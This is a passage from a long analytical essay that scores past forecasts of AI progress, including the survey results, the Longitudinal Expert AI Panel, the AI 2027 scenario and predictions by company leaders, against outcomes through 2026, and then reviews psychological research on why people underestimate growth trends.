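On a logarithmic scale, the pace ratio for revenue depends on the starting figure, which the survey gave as $4.7 billion a year for the three companies combined. Growth from there to the median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4-fold, or 1.8 doublings, and growth to the actual $30.4 billion is 6.5-fold, or 2.7 doublings. The ratio is therefore 1.5, compared with 2.3 on a linear scale.

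But the $4.7 billion was out of date because it used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Actual growth from there was 4.75-fold, while reaching $16 billion required 2.5-fold growth, so the ratio rises to 1.7.

That higher figure is a little unfair to participants, since none of them had the $6.4 billion to start from. Many seem to have reasoned by multiplying, for example by saying that revenue would double or triple in a year. If the median participant had applied the same 3.4-fold growth to the correct starting figure, the forecast would have been about $22 billion and the ratio 1.3. The outdated starting figure therefore explains a good part of the miss, but not all of it. There is less evidence that people confused annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) with revenue over the whole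 year. Of 33 participants who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two clearly meant the yearly total.

Revenue was also the only question on which many ranges were too narrow, with only 58% containing the outcome. So the group needed both a higher median and wider ranges on that question.

The same people greatly overestimated public concern about AI. A few thought that more than 5% of Americans would soon name technology as the country's most important problem, because of job losses or fears about safety. The actual share rose from about 0.4% to 0.6%. Participants who work in AI may well overestimate how much other people think about it.

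AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its survey group had a median date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and that good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest the world is on track for that date. The survey results give a reason to doubt this. Participants who expected HLMI after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it sooner, and the slight difference in their favor was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about what those scores imply, so a year of accurate forecasts did little to settle the longer-term question. Three of the project's staff, who expect rapid change, finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. They beat most other participants on Cybench and on public concern, and did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where progress was slower than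 they had expected.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger exercise in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three rounds, with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, AI company employees, economists and policy researchers. Each round has five or six questions, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each one. For most quantities, panelists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts.

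The panel's organizers checked who had responded more carefully than most survey organizers do. Of the experts who replied, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving these respondents less weight, to match their share of the invited group, barely changed the overall results.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and graded its forecasts in October 2026. The table combines Todd's figures with the panel's own for forecasts that outcomes have already surpassed.

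| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by end of 2026 | Experts 14% | 33–53% around the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by end of 2030 | Experts 33% | 33–53% around the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
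| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts 20% by 2030 | September 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most panelists about 4% | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks worst, since AI passed the experts' 2030 figure more than four years early. The pace ratio isn't meaningful here, because scores have nearly reached the ceiling. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, so scores on the corrected test don't measure quite what panelists forecast in 2025. But AI had already scored 40% on the uncorrected test at the end of 2025, above the 32% that Todd had forecast for the end of 2026, and his forecast was higher than most panelists'.

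Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Just after they finished, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median expert's forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

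This miss looks smaller in raw numbers. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. When panelists answered, each of the top four models had solved one, and they had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 then solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the median expert's 14% for the end of 2026 amounts to about two problems. A forecaster could easily be wrong by a few problems. The question also counts the best score any model ever gets on any quarter's set of problems, so a lucky set can raise the answer and later results can't lower it.

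At the end of April and in early May 2026, panelists forecast the time horizon measure of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, an increase of about 1.2 doublings. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, an increase of 1.05 doublings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this left more than seven months for further increases. But the whole increase came from one new model, so it doesn't show how fast the measure would rise in the rest of the year. Todd had forecast about six hours by the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track.

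Forecasters missed by less on the use of AI at work, and most of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The panel's organisers told them that AI was assisting with 2% of work hours, but researchers later revised their estimate for November 2024 to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panelists' forecast of about 4% was double the figure they were given, but roughly the same as the revised midpoint. Use grew to 5.7% over the period, an increase of less than half from that midpoint. As with the outdated revenue figure in the AI Digest survey, the starting figure was too low and pulled the forecasts down.

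### Money and mathematics

Superforecasters expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) estimates their revenue at about $30 billion at the end of 2025 and $105 billion by August 2026. If the superforecasters started from $30 billion, they expected revenue to triple in a year, but it grew 3.5-fold in about eight months.

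They had good reasons to expect no more than that. Revenue had tripled in 2024 and grown more than fourfold in 2025, but growth that fast usually slows as a company gets larger, and the companies were planning for less. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold growth at most. So far, the trend baseline would have been more accurate than these cautious expectations. Extending 2025's growth for another year gives more than $120 billion by the end of 2026, and in August revenue was on course to reach at least that. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading AI companies may turn out too high.

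The panel did somewhat better on mathematics than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Its median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. That implies a 50% chance in the late 2030s, about 15 years before the 2054 date AI Impacts' respondents gave at the end of 2024. But the panel's question was easier, because substantial help counted. Experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving 10% or less and another quarter giving 50% or more.

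AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, only about a year into a forecast period of more than five years. The early date makes the 20% estimate look more like an underestimate, though one such event doesn't prove that the forecast was unsound, since events given a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving the problem by the end of 2027, and admits having assumed a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

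Todd also notes that some forecasts of little change were correct. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and there have been none. Adding the same upward correction to every forecast would have made these wrong.

### Forecasts that can only fail early

Unresolved forecasts may make the panel look more uniformly slow than it is, because a forecast can often be shown to be too low before its deadline, but not too high. In October 2026, Todd could already mark a forecast of $90 billion in revenue by December as too low, but nobody could yet call a forecast of $225 billion too high. The same applies to the questions about 2030 and 2040, which include AI's share of American electricity, white-collar employment, and the number of driverless ride-hailing trips. AI might fall well short of the median forecast on several of these, but nobody will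 know for years.

The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too low whatever happens later, because AI has already passed the levels forecast for 2030. These misses may be typical of the panel's forecasts, or they may only be the ones that could be proved wrong this early. Of Todd's five formal forecasts that had outcomes, three were within the range Todd gave and two were much too slow. This suggests that a typical panelist, whose forecasts were lower, missed more often, but five forecasts is a very small sample.

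### The scenario question

One controversial question from the panel's first round described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues originally reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

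Commenters on the panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), pointed out that the question had asked for a share of the panel, not a probability. Predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose the rapid description could answer 25%. So could an expert who thinks there is a 25% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone chooses it, and a 75% chance that nobody does. Only the second expert thinks progress might be indisputably rapid. The institute agreed to change its wording, and the report now describes the average expert as expecting 23% of the panel to choose the rapid description.

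Critics also complained that even the slow description was ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person around eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some homes. No option described less progress. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anyone expecting less could still pick the slow description. The author added that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. Both replies are fair, but calling that much progress "slow" could still have nudged people's answers upward.

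At least one part of the slow description now looks too cautious. In it, AI systems rarely find new and workable solutions to difficult problems, which was no longer true in mathematics by autumn 2026. In 2030, the panel's own opinions will settle the question, so unlike the benchmark questions, it will never test forecasts against an outside measurement.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

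Experts on the panel usually expected more progress than the public did. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more progress, and the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% and more in 21%. On FrontierMath, the median member of the public expected 50% by 2030 and the median expert 75%, and both were far too low. The typical gap was modest. Ignoring ties, an expert would have expected faster progress than a member of the public on the same question about 58% of the time. Experts' forecasts differed little between computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy researchers.

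Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts in the early rounds, and where they disagreed they tended to expect slightly less progress. This matches the 2022 tournament, in which they gave the AI results much lower probabilities than the experts did. In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. That ranking may already be out of date, because in spring 2026 superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public.

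The revision test can also be run on the same people in the panel. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, panelists rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver on which credit cards are at 7 and electricity is at 8. Among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The superforecasters' average rose nearly twice as much as the experts'. Most individuals changed their answers little, but 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by that much.

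Some forecasters were closer to the truth than the median. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. On FrontierMath, 23% of the experts gave a median of at least 90% by 2030. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. All of these forecasters were closer than the median, though even the FrontierMath group expected AI to take years longer than it did.

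The AI Digest group's answers on FrontierMath differed more from the panel's than the panel's subgroups differed from each other. At the start of 2025, the group's median forecast for the end of that year was 40%, almost exactly the result. Several months later, when AI had already scored 19% on the panel's own measure, most panelists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The AI Digest group made a much better forecast with no better information about the benchmark, and arguably less. The main difference is that its members already believed AI was moving quickly. This makes it hard to blame the panel's errors on AI progress being unforeseeable.

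### How many surprises there were

The number of misses overstates the evidence, because many of them share a cause. The tournament's four AI results and the scores in Steinhardt's contests all came from the rapid improvement of large language models after 2021. The panel's misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the METR time horizon and the Millennium problems came from the faster progress that began around 2024 and continued through 2026. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether this faster pace would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That single judgment would have made a forecaster's predictions too low on every benchmark.

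Revenue could count as a third surprise, because higher test scores don't automatically create demand, and the forecasters who were right about the benchmarks in 2025 were still wrong about revenue. But better models are a large part of why customers paid more, so the revenue surprise is not fully separate from the second.

Forecasters therefore predicted too little change in two or three independent cases. If their medians had been sound, the chance of two misses in that direction would be 1 in 4, and of three, 1 in 8. These figures ignore how far the results were from the forecasts, which was very far for the tournament. They also ignore the failure to adjust. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its finding that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and two months later its own panel underestimated the next benchmark by even more.

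## Scoring AI forecasts that expected fast change

Most of the famous bold forecasts about AI whose deadlines have passed came true late or not at all, so forecasters have not underpredicted change everywhere. But over the past two years, the boldest forecasts have often been closer to the truth than typical ones, and AI reached some of the milestones in typical forecasts years early.

### The AI 2027 scenario

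*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how AI might develop from mid-2025 through 2027. In its scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. During 2027 its systems go from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning they far outperform the best people at almost all intellectual work. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is the blogger who checked AI Impacts' surveys.

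The scenario is somewhat faster than its authors' median forecasts. They set it in 2027 because they thought that was the most likely single year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would leave about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. The table shows some of the predictions, including one for 2026 that Todd checked.

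| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38bn | About $65bn |

The graders measured how fast each quantity changed relative to the scenario. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion two to three months later, but OpenAI took six months, and the graders put the pace for valuation at 44%. The scenario expected the score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85%, but it rose by 2.5 points, about 20% of the expected pace.

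The 65% is an average by category, so the many items about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, don't dominate it. One item, the graders' estimate of "uplift" (how much AI speeds up a company's own research), scored only 17%. In comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts, two of the graders explained that they had lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting date. Suppose the scenario had uplift growing from 30% to 60% over a year, and the graders later decided that it had really grown from 10% to 40%. Uplift would have grown by 30 points in both cases, but measured from the scenario's starting point of 30%, it would have grown by only 10, a third of the predicted pace.

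The graders also used the 65% to move the scenario's dates. The scenario's final acceleration started at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives 32 months, which moves the start to the end of 2027. The same calculation moves the end of the acceleration from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030.

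A note added in July 2026 raised the estimated pace to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70–90%, depending on the items and the method of averaging. Part of this rise may come from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, such as the one for SWE-bench Verified. The update also lists a failure that the pace doesn't measure. In the scenario, the Chinese government had brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened.

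*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, was more favorable. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. That is too generous, since the best SWE-bench Verified score was only about 81% at the end of 2025, below the 85% predicted for mid-2025.

None of these gradings tests the scenario's most controversial part, in which AI suddenly begins to take over most office work in early 2027. As a reader of Second Thoughts pointed out, progress in the scenario looks fairly ordinary until then. Someone who expected no such leap could have made similar predictions for 2025.

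### The November update

In their latest assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) instead conclude that AI is now speeding up research by more than the scenario predicted, and put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. They rely on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically did, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2^0.8.

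METR would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, which by the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4. Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Uplift was one of the scenario's worst predictions in February and the main reason for calling it too slow in November, so the verdict depends heavily on a quantity that nobody can observe directly.

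If METR is right, even these forecasters underpredicted change. In August, their model's fastest forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

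The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. Between mid-2024 and April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the final acceleration moved from 2027 to 2028. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. The dates then moved earlier three times in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. All three 2026 revisions followed the same burst of progress, so they count as about one surprise on the revision test.

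### What company leaders predicted

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025, transcript). Many people leave out the "may" when they repeat the second prediction.

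Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The most favourable reading is that he meant Anthropic's, and even there the prediction was late. About seven months after he made it, the safety research group Redwood Research estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%, though AI's overall share might be near 90% if one-off scripts counted. By then Amodei had already called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "on many teams".

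Later figures from Anthropic conflict. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool, put the share of code written by AI at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). In June, the company said that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of newly merged production code, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026). By Cherny's figure, Amodei's prediction took at most ten months to come true. By the company's figure, it probably took at least fifteen, since Anthropic would likely have said so if the share had passed 90%.

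The prediction was also less dramatic than it sounds. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Writing code is also only part of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

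Other leaders' predictions for 2025 did worse. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both as missed, along with Amodei's. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, a bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

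The ledger tracks what it calls the loudest predictions, which are likely to be too bold. Its verdict on Altman's prediction is also debatable, because he said only that the change might happen, and Anthropic's coding agent was already earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

Todd judges the leaders more favourably, finding them only a little too optimistic. He says that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well. Amodei's prediction about code roughly fits this rule. Todd also says that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

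The rule is looser than it sounds, because it allows a prediction to take three times as long as stated. It would give Musk, who forecast about 20 months, until 2029, and Altman until the start of 2028. A threefold error makes a six-month forecast only a year late, but it would make a five-year forecast ten years late.

The leaders' most important predictions cannot be scored yet. In 2025 Anthropic expected what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explained why this was unlikely. Amodei was less definite in the March 2025 talk. He said he was 70 or 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any remote job within two, three or maybe four years, which puts his latest date in 2029.

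### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, according to the AI Forecast Ledger. Researchers expect the country to stay short of radiologists for decades.

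These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they don't measure how well AI reads scans. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses, so even excellent scan-reading software leaves much of the job to people. Cheaper readings can also increase the number of scans that doctors order.

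Forecasts of driverless cars were years too early. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix eight years later, in 2020. In 2016 Ford promised a driverless car for ride-hailing by 2021, but its main partner on the project closed in 2022. Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" the next year. Tesla's service began in 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each.

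The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 because he thought people expected too much too soon. He promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. Many give a date before which something will not happen, and these have mostly held up well. For example, he expected no driverless taxi service with fixed stops in a major American city before 2022.

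A prediction that something won't happen before a given date fails only if the event comes early. It is still correct if the event comes decades later, so a high score on a list of such predictions can't show that the forecaster expected too little change. At least one of Brooks's predictions arguably failed. He said that no driverless service would let passengers choose their own pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo was doing this in San Francisco by 2024, and by spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Brooks stresses that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck, so whether the service counts as driverless depends on the definition.

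Driverless cars fit Amara's law so far, at least in the short run. Forecasters expected them too soon, and a well-known sceptic later probably expected them too late.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study

People often dismiss predictions of human-level AI because earlier ones failed. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer did not beat the reigning chess champion in a match until 1997. People usually cite a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, as evidence of a wider pattern. Armstrong also organised the later gradings of Kurzweil's predictions.

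Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like those whose dates had not, which suggested that forecasters had not learned much. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that this result came from a misreading of the data. Armstrong and Sotala had thought that one column showed whether each person was an expert, when it recorded how the person had reached the prediction.

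The failure of every expired prediction is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every earlier date was bound to be wrong, even if the forecaster was unbiased. As with other unresolved forecasts, only the dates that were too early can be proved wrong so far. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, a prediction of 2000 will have been 30 years early and a prediction of 2100 will have been 70 years late, but today we know only that the first was wrong. The 95 predictions also concern a single event, so they can only ever be scored against one outcome.

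The clustering around 20 years is more informative. If people name about the same number of years whenever someone asks, their answers don't depend on the evidence available at the time, much as Alexander suspected of the AI Impacts respondents. A date they give without supporting evidence then deserves little weight, but it isn't evidence that the change will come later. The clustering also gives no reason to discount forecasts based on measured trends, which readers can check.

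### Tests and the economy

Forecasts that AI would soon transform the economy have been less accurate than forecasts about what AI can do. AI has not yet had large effects on output and employment, which can seem inconsistent with the growth in AI companies' revenue, which was ahead of even the AI 2027 scenario by autumn 2026.

AI companies' revenue could triple without much visible effect on national statistics because it is small relative to the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue passed $100 billion in July 2026, while the American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. Even if every customer were American, that revenue would equal about a third of one percent of output. AI assisted with 5.7% of American work hours at the end of 2025. If it made that work 25% faster, total output would rise by about 1.4%, spread over several years.

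Revenue may understate AI's effect, since customers usually gain more than they pay. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue was about $60 billion in spring 2026. Second Thoughts called this extremely high for such a young technology, but far below what agents should be earning if they are as capable as the benchmarks suggest. It attributed the gap to the difficulty of fitting AI into businesses and to abilities that are more uneven than the scores imply. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, replied that such fast revenue growth suggests many businesses are adopting AI quickly. Adoption can be fast and still lag behind capability, so both can be right.

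The lack of large economic effects by late 2026 does not count against forecasts of large effects a few years later. If the two companies' revenue tripled in each of the next two years, it would reach $900 billion, about 3% of the present American economy, which would be clearly visible in economic statistics. If revenue growth slowed sharply before then, forecasts of rapid economic change would be too early, even if forecasts of the test scores had been right.

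## Finding the cause of the error

Two forecasters can give the same number but need different corrections. Suppose a company's sales are 100 and have been rising by 10 a year, so the trend baseline for five years ahead is 150. Two analysts each forecast 130. The first drew the trend line by eye and made it too shallow. The second knows that the company's main patent expires in three years. Raising both forecasts to 150 would improve the first but worsen the second.

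Old forecasts rarely show which kind of mistake the forecaster made. Experiments can, because the researcher sets the pattern and knows what a good forecast would be. The weakness of experiments is that most participants are untrained and spend a few minutes on made-up numbers.

### Rising lines drawn too shallow

When people extend a graph of a rising or falling quantity, they usually draw the line less steeply than the data warrant. Psychologists call this trend damping. Eggleton reported it in 1982, and Lawrence and Makridakis in 1989. The usual explanation was that people start from the last point on the graph and don't move far enough from it.

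Harvey and Reimers (2013) tested that explanation in *Trend Damping*. In one experiment, they showed people graphs of a company's sales over 50 periods and asked them to click where the next eight figures would fall, with bonuses for the most accurate. The sales followed straight lines with random noise added. The table shows the average results from 243 people for three of the eight lines. The pace ratio is the true slope divided by the forecast slope.

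| True slope | Forecast slope, little noise | Forecast slope, more noise | Pace ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 0.67 and 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.28 | 0.95 and 0.96 |
| 6.2 | 5.42 | 4.89 | 1.14 and 1.27 |

People drew steep lines too shallow and shallow lines too steep. Someone who only stayed too close to the last point would never draw a shallow line too steep. Harvey and Reimers argue that people pull every line toward the steepness they are used to. For a noisy line with a slope of 3.8, people forecast 3.15 when it was the steepest in the set and 3.90 when most of the other lines were steeper. People also underestimated growth when they saw only one graph, so they must bring some idea of normal growth with them. Harvey and Reimers cite a 1983 study by Keren, in which Israelis underestimated the growth of food prices much less than Canadians did, apparently because they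 had lived with higher inflation.

If that is right, forecasters would expect too little change in fields that move much faster than they are used to, and too much in fields that barely move. This matches the record on solar power and hydrogen, but the effect in the experiment is too small to explain the solar forecasts. The experiment's pace ratio was 1.3, compared with 3.5 for the climate modellers' projections.

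Damping is also often sensible. Populations, epidemics and new products tend to follow S-curves, and Lawrence and Makridakis thought that damping "appears to reflect a good deal of common sense". Statistical forecasts that let a trend fade were more accurate at longer horizons than forecasts that extended it in full, both on 1,001 real series from one forecasting competition and on 3,003 from another. The lines in the experiments never levelled off, so participants were marked down for damping even though it works on real data.

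Technology costs may be an exception, since extrapolations of past cost trends showed no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. A forecast shows signs of harmful damping when it is shallower than the recent trend and comes with no specific reason for a slowdown. "This can't go on" is a fair argument about a trend picked at random, but a much weaker one about a trend that has already outlasted several forecasts of its end.

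### Compound growth

People make a much larger error when something grows by a constant percentage. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue series that followed the formula *y* = e^(*bx*), where *b* sets the speed of growth. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people typically continued such series as if *b* were less than a fifth of its true value. Someone who used exactly a fifth would expect a quantity that doubles every year only to double over five years, when it would actually grow to 32 times its starting amount.

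*Intuition and exponential growth* reports a later experiment in which some people read a disease's daily growth rate and others read how long the number of cases took to double. Each group had 111 to 116 people.

| Growth as described | True number of cases | Median answer | Answers counted as biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
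| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

The correct answers fit an outbreak that starts with 974 cases and grows for 30 days. At 26% a day, cases double ten times. The median answer allowed for about four doublings, so the true pace was 2.5 times the estimated pace on a logarithmic scale. People who read the doubling time allowed for eight doublings, which lowers that ratio to about 1.2. The worst answers came when people were asked how much difference slowing the growth from 26% to 9% would make. The true difference was about 986,000 cases, and the median answer was 8,600. Forecasters face the same kind of question when they judge how a change in the pace of growth will play out over several years.

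The way a graph or question presents growth changes the size of the error. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people forecast the course of an epidemic during the COVID-19 pandemic. They underestimated growth most when the graph had a linear scale and the epidemic was already advanced, while forecasts from logarithmic graphs came close to the target. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that 521 people extended straight lines with little bias but consistently underestimated noisy exponential trends. Showing the inverse of a quantity also helps, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. For example, a graph can show the falling cost of a calculation instead of the rising number of calculations per dollar. Even then, only about a quarter of the people who saw numbers answered correctly.

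People make the same mistake with economic growth. Econlib (2009) quotes a study that asked people to estimate the total effect of annual growth above 1%. The true figure was about 239%, and roughly 90% of participants guessed too low. Experts underestimated it less.

These studies asked for intuitive answers. A professional with a spreadsheet can avoid the error, but experienced people who read graphs by eye still make it. Todd blames some of his low AI forecasts on treating benchmark scores as if they rose by equal steps. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had been thinking of the first rise as closer to one from 10% to 12%.

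Counting doublings of a benchmark score understates progress as the score nears 100%. The best FrontierMath score doubled more than four times in 2025, from 2% to about 41%, but only about once more by September 2026, when it reached 94%. The ratio of solved to unsolved problems doubled about five times in 2025 and about four and a half times in the following nine months, so progress had not slowed. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in between.

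Forecasters can check for this error by converting a forecast into doublings, or into a yearly percentage, and comparing that with the recent past. A forecaster who adds a fixed amount each year to a quantity that has been growing exponentially has probably made the error.

### Too much weight on the latest figure

In *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021), people forecast numbers that had no trend. In the main experiment, 207 people saw 40 past values, then made 40 rounds of forecasts and were paid for accuracy. The numbers varied around zero, and each one kept some fraction of the previous value, called the persistence. With a persistence of 0, each number is unrelated to the one before, and with a persistence of 1, the series wanders at random.

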